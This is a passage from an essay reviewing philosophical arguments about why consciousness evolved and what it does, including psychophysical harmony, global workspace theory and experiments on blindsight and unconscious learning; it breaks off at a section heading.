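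William Robinson, whose books include *Epiphenomenal Mind* (2019), argues that epiphenomenalism is compatible with evolution, but he defends James's version of the evolutionary argument against Joseph Corabi. Corabi's paper, *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, criticises James's version and questions whether the argument's supporters have applied their own insights correctly and consistently. In *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014), published in the same issue of *Disputatio*, Robinson says that there are ways to attack James's argument but that it "remains formidable".

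Robinson and Corabi have both pointed out that interactionists need some luck too. James assumed that an animal would seek out whatever it enjoyed. But if feelings are non-physical things that act on the brain, laws must determine what each feeling makes the brain do, and those laws could apparently have been different. In a world where pleasure made animals pull away, selection would favour animals that felt pleasure when they touched fire, because the pleasure would make them pull back their paws. Feelings would have effects in that world, and selection would act on them, yet harmful things would feel good.

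Kent admits that any equations for how consciousness acts on matter would seem to work just as well if we swapped the labels "pain" and "pleasure", and he has no solution. So the match between good feelings and good outcomes does not clearly favour interactionism over epiphenomenalism. The match is a problem for anyone who believes that experiences and brain states are separate things that laws of nature connect.

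One response is to deny that pain could have had different effects. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that if pain has any power at all, it is the power to make the sufferer try to get rid of it. This is plausible for trying, which is itself mental, but it is less clear why trying to escape should move the body in the right direction. Someone could also coherently claim that a pain's only effect is to put out a candle on the other side of the world.

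### Psychophysical harmony

The candle example comes from the philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, who call the pattern of lucky matches "psychophysical harmony". In *Psychophysical Harmony*, they accept the biologist's explanation of why burns hurt, given the laws that link brains to feelings. But evolution can't change those laws, so it can't explain why the state that makes us avoid burns comes with pain and not with pleasure.

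They also would not accept that only one or two coin tosses remain. A brain state might have come with a neutral feeling, or with none. They say the laws would have been simplest if every brain state had produced the same buzzing noise. Much more has to match than pleasure and pain. When we reach for a ball as if it were round, we have an experience of something round. When we say that red looks more like orange than like green, our experiences of the colours make this true.

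Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that make noises and print words. The first always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and hums before it prints "RISING". A mechanism inside the machine that produces both the noise and the word would fully explain this. The second machine makes a high noise before it prints "HIGH" and a rising noise before it prints "RISING". A shared mechanism alone doesn't explain why these noises fit the words. Cutter and Crummett think our feelings fit our behaviour in the same way, so it isn't enough to say that the brain causes both.

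Someone might answer that pain is bad only because we dislike and avoid it, so any feeling that came with avoidance would be bad and there would be no match to explain. Cutter and Crummett reply that if the badness comes from a feeling of dislike, we still need to explain why that feeling goes with avoidance. If it comes from the behaviour itself, then a mind with no body could have exactly the same experience as someone being tortured without being in a bad state, which they find absurd. I doubt this second reply would persuade anyone who thinks experiences are processes in a body, since they have no reason to trust intuitions about minds without one.

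Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose laws that make feelings fit behaviour. If God's existence is initially a tenth as likely as the alternative, and harmony is fifty times as likely if God exists as under the alternative, then taking harmony into account makes God's existence five times as likely as the alternative. They say the numbers are only illustrative, but the method has the same weakness as the coin. We know of one set of laws, and being able to imagine many others doesn't tell us how probable any of them was.

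Other philosophers look for an answer without a designer. Bradford Saad suggests a basic law of nature by which each experience tends to cause whatever response it gives us most reason to make. Such a law would produce harmony, but it would be unlike any that physicists have found. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises a prior question: why do the laws fit the physical states of our universe so that there are any experiences at all?

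### Kastrup's argument that consciousness cannot have evolved

James argued that consciousness evolved and must therefore do something. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup argues in *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, another IAI essay, that it did not evolve. If the brain produces experience, he says, then experience must help us survive, or natural selection would not have preserved it. But materialists hold that physical things consist entirely of quantities, such as mass and charge, and that only quantities have effects. Experience consists of qualities. Nobody could have told Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, what red looks like by telling her the frequency of red light. So if materialism is true, experience has no effects, and selection can't have favoured it. Kastrup concludes that consciousness has been a basic part of nature from the beginning.

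The first step is the weak one, because experience could be a by-product, like the sound of the heart. A reader made this objection in a comment under the essay. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015) is about the same possibility, which is attractive because it is hard to say what experience adds to reasoning or learning. If experience is a by-product of certain brain processes, it appeared when those processes evolved, whether or not it has any effects.

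The inference that experience has no effects because it has qualities is also doubtful. The Helen Keller example shows that someone can know the numbers without knowing what the experience is like, but the experience could still be the process that the numbers describe.

### If a pain is a brain state

An identity theorist says that a pain is a brain state. If so, the pain causes whatever that state causes, such as someone pulling a hand out of a fire. Clifford can then be right that physical causes are enough, because the pain is one of them, and James can also be right that pains affect what we do and that selection favoured animals that felt them at the right moments.

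Kent thinks an experience can't be the same thing as the complete state of a brain. Nerve cells send roughly ten trillion signals a second, and we are conscious of very little of what they do. An identity theorist can agree and say that the experience is just one of the brain's many processes, perhaps a brain rhythm.

This also changes the question about harmony. Cutter and Crummett accept that if pain is the avoiding state, it is no surprise that the two go together. But they reply that before we knew which state pain was, it might have turned out to be the seeking state, so the good match was still unlikely in advance. Identity theorists disagree about whether pain could have turned out to be the seeking state. Lewis held that we mean by "pain" the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes us try to escape, in which case a state that drew us towards fire would not have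 been pain. Others allow that we could have discovered something different, much as people once didn't know what water was made of. Philosophers also dispute whether an identity can explain anything, but if pain and the avoiding state are one thing, no law had to pair them and their match was not a matter of chance.

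## What jobs have been proposed for consciousness?

If experience does affect what animals do, we still need to know what its effects are. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, thought that researchers seldom asked this properly. He wanted to know what follows once something has become conscious ("then what happens?") and called this the "hard question", as a rival to Chalmers's "hard problem" of why brain processes come with experience at all. He considered Chalmers's problem a distraction and thought that work on his own question promised to dissolve it.

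Suppose you are reading in the kitchen and notice a smell of gas. You might check the stove, remember that a neighbour had a leak last year and warn everyone else in the house. To answer Dennett's question, we have to know which of these things would still have happened if the smell had affected your brain without your noticing it.

Many researchers propose that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible. Lacalli argues in *The function(s) of consciousness* that it gradually widened the range of things an individual can do, and that it lets animals alter their inborn behaviour much faster than evolution could. Fitch and colleagues report wide agreement about flexibility, but most contributors to their journal issue try to give a more specific answer. This is necessary because a bigger brain might also make an animal more flexible.

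Some theorists doubt that consciousness has a function. The philosopher David Rosenthal grants that animals must be awake to look after themselves, but he sees no credible function for the consciousness of particular mental states and thinks it is probably a by-product (discussed in Newen and Montemayor, 2025, *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*).

### Learning almost anything

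The evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka and the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg connect consciousness with learning. Even very simple animals can learn that a touch comes just before a shock. Jablonka and Ginsburg focus on a more powerful ability they call unlimited associative learning, which lets an animal connect almost any new combination of things it perceives with good or bad results. According to Fitch and colleagues, this ability brings together several senses, short-term and long-term memory, valence, and agency (the animal acting for itself).

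Imagine a young reef fish that sees a striped shape and smells something musky at the same time. Half a minute later, when both have gone, an eel bites it. Plenty of other things on the reef are striped, and plenty are musky, but only eels are both. To learn from the bite, the fish has to:

1. join the stripes and the smell into a single cue, because neither means danger without the other;
2. keep some trace of that cue for half a minute, since nothing is left to see or smell when the bite comes;
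3. treat the bite as bad;
4. connect the badness with the earlier cue, and not with the sand and sunlight around it when it was hurt;
5. remember the connection and swim away next time.

A fish that learned this way could also build on what it knew. If it kept encountering the stripes and the smell beside one rock, it could learn to avoid the rock, even though nothing had ever bitten it there. If the eels turned out to be harmless, it could stop avoiding them.

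The first three steps sound a lot like a simple experience. A sight and a smell occur together, they last for a while, and the episode is bad for the fish. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that any animal with unlimited associative learning has at least a minimal form of phenomenal consciousness. They find the ability in all vertebrates, some arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses. They think it first appeared in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, and evolved several times.

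Jablonka and Ginsburg also think that conscious animals then changed the evolution of other species. A predator's ability to spot its prey affects which camouflage works, and a choosy animal's preferences affect which mating displays succeed. They call this "mental selection". It would give consciousness important effects on evolution, but it doesn't explain why the first conscious animals did well.

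Researchers disagree about how this kind of learning relates to conscious experience. Jablonka and Ginsburg call the learning a marker of consciousness, and we could use a marker to identify conscious animals without knowing what consciousness does for them. Fitch and colleagues also describe consciousness as supporting the learning, which would give consciousness a function. Newen and Montemayor take Ginsburg and Jablonka to mean that consciousness consists in this kind of learning, but themselves think that consciousness came first and improved learning.

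If conscious experience supports the learning, we need an explanation of why an unfelt memory would not work as well. A short computer program can record two signals, wait half a minute for a third and then adjust a number. Perhaps brains can bridge such gaps only with the help of experience, but that needs to be tested by experiment, because the list of steps doesn't establish it.

### Choosing between thirst, hunger and a lion

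Animals also have to choose between competing needs. Thirst, hunger and fear are responses to very different things, and there is no obvious way to compare a litre of water with a one-in-fifty chance of death. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that valence solves this problem by acting as a common currency. The animal places every option on one scale from very bad to very good and takes the best one. The philosophers Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch develop the idea in a 2025 paper.

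If a zebra is thirsty and hungry and a lion is lying near the waterhole, we can score each of its options by adding the relief it would bring and subtracting the fear and effort. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Morning | Afternoon, much thirstier | The lion charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink at the waterhole | 4 − 7 = −3 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Graze some way off | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 30 = −27 |
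| Leave the area | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

In the morning the zebra grazes. By the afternoon the lion is no less frightening, but the zebra is thirsty enough to risk drinking. When the lion charges, running away is unpleasant but much better than staying. The zebra doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of thirst, hunger and danger, because it can weigh them all on one scale.

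Brown and Birch do not think every trade-off needs valence. Bacteria balance one chemical against another as they swim, and evolution can build in such simple trade-offs without consciousness. They put the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* closer to bacteria, because it handles its trade-offs fairly inflexibly. Hermit crabs are more flexible. A crab that finds a new shell has to decide whether to leave its old one, and whether to fight if another crab is already inside. In experiments its decision varies with the circumstances, which Brown and Birch take as a sign that it may be weighing feelings.

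Colin Klein and Andrew Barron extend the idea to insects. They suggest that insects compare the values of possible actions through what they call a "phenomenal interface", and they name two brain regions that probably make the comparison.

The currency doesn't obviously have to feel like anything, though. We can find the zebra's best option from the table by arithmetic, and a brain might do the same with the firing rates of a few cells. It is also hard to say from Brown and Birch's comparison how flexible a choice must be before it would need feeling. Hermit crabs seem more flexible than worms, but flexibility comes in degrees.

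Léa Moncoucy and her colleagues suggest that feeling might matter because it gives animals goals they can pursue. Animals know nothing about their reproductive success, so they can't aim at it, but they can seek pleasant feelings and try to end unpleasant ones. On this account, feelings began as rough signals of what was good for the animal and then became goals in their own right, which animals would sometimes pursue even when this made them less likely to survive. This fits human life well. But an animal could also be built to pursue an unfelt internal score, and it would make the same mistakes whenever the score was a poor guide to what was good for it.

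### Making information available to the whole brain

When you noticed the gas, one smell affected your memory, speech and movements. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the job of consciousness is to share information in this way. According to his global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly without our being aware of them. When information from one process enters the workspace, all the others can use it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has developed the theory to describe what nerve cells do, proposing that the brain boosts a signal until it reaches distant regions.

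Before the broadcast, the smell of gas might do no more than make you wrinkle your nose. Afterwards, the rest of your brain can work on it. Newen and Montemayor describe three things that Dehaene thinks consciousness lets us do with information:

- We can keep it for as long as we need it, so you still have the gas in mind after you have left the kitchen.
- We can compress it, so a faint smell, a hiss and an open valve become the single idea of a gas leak.
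- We can pass the compressed version on to further processes, such as the reasoning that stops you from lighting a match.

Dehaene's version of global workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, an essential role. Birds have no layered cortex, but a richly connected region of their brains, the NCL, does similar work. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, quoted in SciTechDaily, concludes that birds meet many of the theory's criteria. If the theory is about what happens to information, it shouldn't matter much where in the brain this happens.

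This proposal gives the clearest answer to Dennett's question, because the broadcast explains why so much follows when something becomes conscious. But it is also the easiest to read as an account of access alone, because Block defined access consciousness in almost exactly the same way, as the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. Newen and Montemayor point out that if Block is right, the theory doesn't cover all of phenomenal consciousness.

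### Giving out credit and blame

The brain does many things at once, but conscious thoughts and decisions seem to come more or less one at a time. Tecumseh Fitch has proposed a function for this seriality. He thinks the brain broadcasts each decision to act to all the relevant circuits so that they can learn from what happens next.

A crow trying to open a box of food might tug a string, tap the lid and push a lever while keeping its balance and watching another crow. When the box opens, only a minority of the brain circuits that were active will have helped to open it. If the brain strengthened all of them, the crow would learn to watch other crows whenever it wanted food.

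Broadcasting each decision, such as "pushing the lever now", would help to solve this. Every circuit would have the same record of the latest decision, so the ones that contributed to it could be credited when the food appeared, or blamed if the lever had given the crow a shock instead. Making decisions one at a time also leaves a clear order of events. The crow might still be unsure whether the string and the lid mattered, but a few more attempts would settle that.

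Dennett had argued that consciousness combines selected parts of the recent past into the present we seem to live in. In Fitch's account, the brain reviews what it has just done so that the animal can do better later. Any animal that learns by trial and error with many circuits working at once would have the same problem, so there is no reason to limit this job to humans.

Unlike the other proposals, Fitch's explains why consciousness might be serial. It is less successful at explaining why the broadcast has to feel like something. The broadcast is meant to solve what computer scientists call the credit assignment problem, and many programs solve that problem by keeping records that nobody thinks are experiences.

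### Alarm, alertness and thinking about oneself

The philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor think it is a mistake to look for just one job. In their ALARM theory, they distinguish basic arousal, general alertness and reflexive consciousness, each of which helps animals in a different way. General alertness brings a richer kind of experience than basic arousal. Reflexive consciousness is general alertness directed at one's own mind or somebody else's, and it adds no further kind of experience.

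| Form | What attention is like | Memory it mainly uses | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arousal | A strong signal seizes it | Short-term memory and memory for skills | To raise the alarm when the body is in danger |
| General alertness | The animal directs it towards a goal | Short-term and long-term memory | To learn how the world works and find new ways to act |
| Reflexive consciousness | The animal directs it at its own mind or another's | The same, with the ability to think back and ahead | To make long-term plans and get on in a complex society |

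Newen and Montemayor's main example of basic arousal is someone who touches a hot stove. The hand starts to pull back before the pain begins, so the pain can't cause the withdrawal. They argue that the pain is useful afterwards because it keeps the hand away from the stove and makes the person rest the hand while it heals. It also works for dangers of every kind, including new ones, and can teach the person to avoid something after a single accident. They think unconscious learning is usually slower and narrower.

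They add that people who cannot feel pain tend not to live long. This shows how much we need a system that detects injury, but many of these people lack both the feeling and the information because their nerves fail to deliver the damage signals. To find out what the feeling adds, we would need someone whose brain received and used the signals normally but who felt nothing. Harnad's injured animal is such a case, and the stove example does not show that it is impossible.

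Newen and Montemayor think basic arousal evolved early, at least in vertebrates, and doesn't depend on the cortex. Cats whose cortex has been completely removed can still move about purposefully, find their way by sight and touch, and learn to choose the right arm of a maze from a visual cue. Children born without most of the cortex seem to show comfort and distress. When Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques, the monkeys woke up. They responded to pain and to what they perceived, but Newen and Montemayor think they were not alert enough for tasks that need focused attention. These cases suggest that the cortex isn't needed for responsiveness. It is harder to say whether the cats felt anything, and Huxley faced the same difficulty with his frogs.

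General alertness lets an animal pick out one thing among many. If we see smoke while somebody is talking to us, we can ignore the conversation and look for the source, and so learn that smoke comes from fire. Newen and Montemayor find this ability in many mammals, including mice.

Their best example of how the three forms work together is a waiter holding a very hot plate. Basic arousal makes him want to drop it. General alertness lets him consider that he might lose his job, or burn somebody, and decide to put up with a small injury. With reflexive consciousness, people may also hold on because they want others to admire how much pain they can stand. If the plate is hot enough, though, basic arousal makes him drop it.

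Reflexive consciousness doesn't require language. Chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies can recognise themselves in mirrors, as children usually can by about eighteen months. Robert Hampton tested whether monkeys can tell how good their own memory is. He showed them a picture and, after a delay, asked them to find it among four. They got a good reward if right and nothing if wrong, but they could refuse the test and take a smaller reward. They refused more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten. Newen and Montemayor conclude that the monkeys were aware of their own memory. But the monkeys' brains may have tracked how strong each memory was and used this to choose, without the monkeys being aware of anything.

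### Staying alive

Stibel (2026), in the *Frontiers in Neuroscience* paper *From chemistry to cognition*, proposes that consciousness is tied to self-preservation. The argument starts with cells, long before brains existed. A starving cell could digest its own membrane, which is nutritious and always available. This might fuel a quick burst of reproduction, but a cell that had digested its own machinery could not use the next food it found. Cells that used their reserves first, and broke down only damaged parts, would do better over many cycles of plenty and scarcity.

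Stibel calls this "proto-control" and doesn't claim that cells are conscious. As bodies became more complicated, their local control systems interfered with each other, so animals needed a higher level, "meta-control", to resolve conflicts between a few of them. He identifies consciousness with a third level, "settlement control", which brings the whole animal to one decision when simpler methods are unreliable.

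Stibel gives the example of a hungry animal that finds food in an exposed place and isn't sure whether a predator is near. Its hunger, fear and memories, and the effort involved, all affect the decision. Going for the food might be fatal, so the animal gives more weight to the signs of danger. Its attention, heartbeat, muscles and memory of the event then shift together, and it retreats.

The zebra faced much the same choice, but Stibel requires only that the animal can weigh its options in a shared format, covering things like urgency and confidence. The options don't have to be reduced to one number. He also requires that the animal's survival be at stake and depend on how it regulates itself. This is why he thinks today's chatbots are not conscious, however capable they become. They have no body to maintain, and they lose nothing essential when they make mistakes.

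He finds the best evidence of settlement in primates. Insects coordinate information from several senses very well, but he leaves open whether they can settle conflicts across the whole animal. He is also undecided about octopuses because their nervous systems are spread through the body. One of his testable predictions is that people should become more intensely conscious when their needs conflict, and not merely when there is more to see and hear.

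Stibel's answer to why any of this should involve experience is that the feeling "is the settlement viewed from the inside". He argues that a detached, third-person description of the situation could not commit an animal to a decision, because the decision has to matter to the animal itself. This is a good reason to think that the brain's control system must treat some outcomes as good or bad for the animal's own body, but it doesn't follow that the animal must feel them.

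### Do these explain experience, or only access?

Each of these proposals describes something useful that a brain might do, and we can ask Harnad's question of each: would the same mechanism work without the feeling? Global broadcast and credit assignment are about getting information to where an animal can use it, so they mainly explain access.

The proposals about learning, choice and alarm seem closer to experience because they mention pain and pleasure. They may partly explain which feelings we have. If animals have feelings and use them to compare options, a burn should feel bad, and a drink should feel good when they are thirsty. This fits James's view. But in these accounts pain is useful because it lasts, takes priority and applies to injuries of every kind, and an unfelt signal could apparently do the same.

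*Beyond Cortical Signatures* raises the same problem for research on how living things maintain themselves, which explains in detail how organisms regulate their own bodies but leaves open how this leads to felt experience. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* goes further, arguing that global workspace theory and its main rivals have all failed to explain why brain processes come with experience, and that no physical theory ever could. The complaint about their failure so far is fair, but thirty years without an answer doesn't show that an answer is impossible, and plenty of scientific problems have taken longer to solve.

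### The functionalist answer

Functionalists think no further explanation is needed. They hold that what kind of mental state something is depends on its causes and its effects on the rest of the mind and the body. Pain, on this view, is whatever state is caused by injury, grabs our attention, makes us want it to stop and teaches us to avoid its cause. For functionalists, explaining how an animal came to have such a state also explains how it came to feel pain.

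If experience is like the heart, it is one of several things that could do a job, and we can ask why evolution didn't use another. For a functionalist, experience is more like pumping. Just as an artificial heart really pumps, any creature whose insides did the job of pain would really be in pain, whatever it was made of. On this view, our ancestors could not have had unfeeling competitors that worked the same way they did, because any animal that worked that way would have had feelings.

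Stibel says that a system that settles its conflicts in the right way already has a first-person point of view, so it is not a zombie. In his view, something that only copied the outward behaviour would no more be conscious than a computer simulation of flight would fly. Dennett, more radically, thought that learning what happens after something becomes conscious would also show why people are so convinced that there is more to explain, and that some of these convictions would turn out to be illusions.

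The main objection is that functionalists have assumed what they needed to show. A description of how the heart's parts work explains why blood flows, but a complete description of how a zebra weighs its thirst against the danger of a lion doesn't seem to show that the zebra feels thirsty. Weighing thirst in this way may be the same thing as feeling it, but that doesn't follow from the description.

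A functionalist can reply that this gap is in our concepts and not in the zebra. We think about pain one way when we feel it and another way when we describe its causes and effects, but the two concepts might refer to the same thing, as those of water and H2O do. This reply shows only that the identity could be true, and experiments may not settle whether it is. Stibel says that tests could show whether a machine met his conditions, but that no experiment could establish that it was conscious.

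Functionalists also have to say exactly which job counts. Stibel notes that self-driving cars and corporations settle competing demands, but he excludes them because they act on behalf of passengers or shareholders and have no stake of their own. Most people would want to exclude these cases too, but we would still need some other reason to think that having a stake of one's own makes the difference between feeling and not feeling.

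The choice also affects which animals we think are conscious. If experience is flexible weighing of needs, hermit crabs probably have it. If it is settlement in Stibel's sense, insects may not have it, but if it is unlimited associative learning, some insects do. Watching these animals won't tell us which definition is right, because people who disagree about the definition can agree about everything the animals do. Humans are easier to study because they can tell us whether they have noticed something.

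## Do experiments show that experience makes a difference?

Psychologists study what awareness does by showing people things they fail to notice. An experimenter might flash a shape on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with a jumble of black and white squares, called a mask. People often say they saw only the mask. The experimenter compares how people behave after shapes they report seeing and after shapes they report missing. If the unseen shapes affect them just as much, the effect doesn't require awareness. If only the seen shapes have an effect, awareness may help produce it.

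The method depends on finding out what people saw. Many experimenters ask them. Others call a shape unseen only if people do no better than chance when they have to say which shape it was. These two tests can give different results, and blindsight is the best-known example.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, can leave someone blind in part of their visual field. In the 1970s Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost asked such patients to guess where a light had appeared in the blind part. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* reports that the patients could locate the light, though they insisted that they saw nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this ability blindsight. Some patients are right more than 80% of the time in such tests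 while believing that they are only guessing.

Blindsight patients rarely use this ability unless someone asks them to guess. A thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. Some writers concluded that the function of experience is to let what we perceive guide what we do. Block objected that the patient lacks both access to the glass and an experience of it, so the missing access could explain why the patient doesn't reach.

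Patients with blindsight may also have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing, as Kim and Chong (2026) suggest in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*. In some studies, blindsight seems to disappear when researchers replace the question "did you see it?" with a four-step scale from no experience to a clear one. Kim and Chong think researchers have overestimated blindsight, though they don't deny that it exists.

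Signal detection theory explains how a reluctance to say "yes" could produce this result. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give a particular answer. The usual measure of the first is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people say "yes" when there is something to see, and the false alarm rate is how often they say it when there isn't. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a cautious person says "yes" to 50% of faint lights and 16% of blank screens, while a bolder person says "yes" to 84% of the lights and 50% of the blanks. Both have a d′ of 1, so they are equally sensitive to the lights, but the cautious person denies seeing half of them, while the bolder person denies seeing only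 about one in six.

Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to get around this problem by testing healthy volunteers. On each trial they showed two flickering sequences, only one of which contained a striped patch, and asked people to judge the patch's tilt in both and to bet on their answers. People began betting sensibly at about the same point as they began judging the tilt correctly. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* reports that this gave no evidence of blindsight in people with undamaged brains.

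Researchers can therefore disagree about what consciousness does while looking at the same results. If we believe people who say they did not see the pictures, their correct guesses suggest that consciousness does little for perception. But if we trust only the test, the guesses show that the pictures were not really invisible. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* describes this disagreement in detail.

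### Sums that nobody saw

In 2012 Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and their colleagues reported that people could do arithmetic without awareness. They showed one eye a rapidly changing pattern, which can keep people from noticing a still image in front of the other eye for a second or more. The hidden image was a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4. A number then appeared in plain view, and people read it aloud slightly faster when it was the answer to the problem, in this case 2. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition.

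If this is right, people can carry the result of one step into the next without being aware of either step. That would count against Dehaene's view that passing results from one process to another is part of what consciousness is for.

Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found much weaker evidence for unconscious arithmetic. The effect shrank when they accounted for some numbers being quicker to read than others. Their direct test also did not support a difference between subtraction and addition. Other researchers had already tried and failed to reproduce the original results, and Moors and Hesselmann concluded that the evidence was inconclusive.

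Another problem with many studies of this kind is that researchers often give people a short test of whether they could see the hidden images, then analyse only those who failed it. Someone who can see a little may fail by bad luck. On a test of twenty questions with two possible answers each, a person who would be right 60% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of scoring ten or fewer, which looks like guessing. The supposedly unaware group will then include some people who saw part of the sums, and they may produce the whole effect.

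### Learning from unseen rewards

Learning from reward matters more to animals than subtraction does, and is central to several of the proposals about what consciousness is for. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues tested whether people could learn this way from symbols they didn't see.

Twenty volunteers watched a masked symbol flash for 33 or 50 milliseconds and then chose between a risky response and a safe one. If they took the risk, one symbol won them £1, another lost them £1 and a third did nothing. The experimenters told them to follow their intuition. By the end they chose correctly 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they won about £7.50 on average. In a separate test, they judged whether two masked symbols differed and were right only 48% of the time. When they saw the symbols unmasked,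 they didn't recognise any, but they preferred the ones that had won them money.

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015, *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*) reported the same kind of learning in two experiments, but only when people attended to the place where the unseen symbol appeared.

Another group has since tried repeatedly to reproduce the effect and failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, used a more sensitive version of the original task and found evidence that people were not learning. They then hid the symbols by a different method, shortened the delay before the outcome and replaced the money with a more basic kind of reward, and people still didn't learn. Skora and others also carried out a registered replication, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers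 collect the data. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists that attempt as a failure.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared how the same people learned from seen and unseen (masked) symbols. They analysed 25 of the 38 people they recruited, excluding the others mainly because they had seen too many of the masked symbols. With visible symbols, the average d′ for telling the rewarding symbol from the punishing one was 2.90, about what someone would get by approaching 93% of the rewarding symbols and 7% of the punishing ones. With masked symbols it was 0.03, which indicates no learning. People who had learned the symbols in plain view also couldn't respond correctly once the experimenters masked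 them.

In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) tested whether habits, which might seem the behaviour most likely to run without awareness, depend on consciously perceiving a stimulus. They trained people for 400 trials to "take" or "pass" symbols that led to pictures of two brands of ice cream. They then changed which brand was worth points, so that the trained response was right for some symbols and wrong for others. The percentages below show how often the 75 people in the final analysis responded correctly.

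| What people should now do | Symbol in plain view | Masked symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Take, as trained | 86% | 46% |
| Take, against training | 54% | 44% |
| Pass, as trained | 86% | 56% |
| Pass, against training | 67% | 56% |

When the symbols were in plain view, people did much better if the right response was the one they had practised, so their habits were affecting their responses. When the symbols were masked, the training made no difference. People tended to pass whatever the masked symbol was, which is why they did slightly better when passing was correct.

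*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes an experiment in which people squeezed a handle harder after an unseen picture of a large sum of money than after one of a small sum. They knew from the instructions that squeezing harder would earn them more. In another experiment, former opioid addicts pressed a lever to get doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. These results suggest that a reward people aren't aware of can change how hard they try, but not that they can learn what to do from it.

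I think the evidence now favours Skora's group on learning, because the original study had only twenty people and the later attempts tested directly for the absence of an effect. It is less clear that people failed to learn because they were unaware of the masked symbols. The mask may have left too little information in the brain for any kind of learning. Skora and colleagues used pale symbols that they could leave on the screen for longer, which helps. But they also discarded the 17% of masked trials on which people identified a feature of the symbol with some confidence, and those were probably the trials with the strongest signals.

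### Learning across a gap

The young reef fish in the previous section had to connect an eel's stripes with a bite that came half a minute later. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested people with a much shorter gap. They repeatedly played a sound and then blew a puff of air at the eye, until people began to blink at the sound. In one version the sound continued until the puff came, and in the other a silence of half a second or a second separated the two.

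Patients with amnesia learned to blink at a sound when it overlapped with a puff of air to the eye, but not when there was a gap between the two. Healthy volunteers watched a silent film during the experiment and afterwards answered questions about what had happened. When the sound and the puff overlapped, they learned to blink even if they hadn't worked out which sound came before the puff. When there was a gap, only those who had worked it out learned. Clark and Squire's results suggested that learning across a gap needs awareness.

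Later critics dispute the finding that people can learn without awareness when there is no gap between the sound and the puff. They argue that supposed cases of unconscious conditioning have often failed in repeat experiments or relied on questionnaires that were poor at detecting what people knew. In one later blinking experiment, instructions that made people more aware of how the sounds and puffs were related also greatly increased their learning. If the critics are right, even this simpler kind of learning depends on awareness in humans, so the gap is not what matters.

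But everyone in Clark and Squire's experiment could hear the sounds. Some people didn't know that one sound predicted the puff, and that knowledge is a matter of access. The result gives little reason to think that hearing the sound has to feel like anything for the learning to work.

### Stronger signals

When people perform better on a task when they see a shape, the conscious experience may not be the cause. Experimenters usually make a shape visible by showing it for longer, making it brighter or weakening the mask. Each of these also strengthens the signal in the brain, which could improve performance by itself. A traffic camera reads number plates better at noon than at dusk without being aware of them. *Consciousness science* (2025), an overview of the field, lists signal strength and task performance among the factors that researchers must rule out before crediting an effect to consciousness.

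This flaw makes it easy to credit awareness with too much. If people can plan, learn and remember only with visible shapes, the reason may simply be that these abilities need good information. The flaw affects both Skora's experiments and the brain scans that compare seen with unseen shapes.

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham looked for two conditions in which people did equally well at a task but differed in how often they said they had seen the target.

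Lau and Passingham flashed a square or a diamond, then a mask that fitted around its outline. As the delay before this kind of mask gets longer, accuracy first falls and then rises, so a short delay and a longer one can give the same accuracy. The extracts in MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006) give the two delays as 33 and 100 milliseconds. People told squares from diamonds about equally well at both, but they were more likely to say they had just guessed at the shorter one. One area near the front of the brain was more active at the longer delay, and Lau and Passingham linked it to the subjective side of seeing.

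Two attempts to repeat the result had different outcomes. FORRT lists a successful replication by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. But Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared once they measured performance with a test that a preference for one answer couldn't distort.

Even a successful matched design cannot show whether awareness helps with the task used for matching. If awareness helped people tell squares from diamonds, choosing conditions with equal accuracy would hide the benefit. The design is useful for testing whether awareness helps with something else.

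### More confidence, but little benefit

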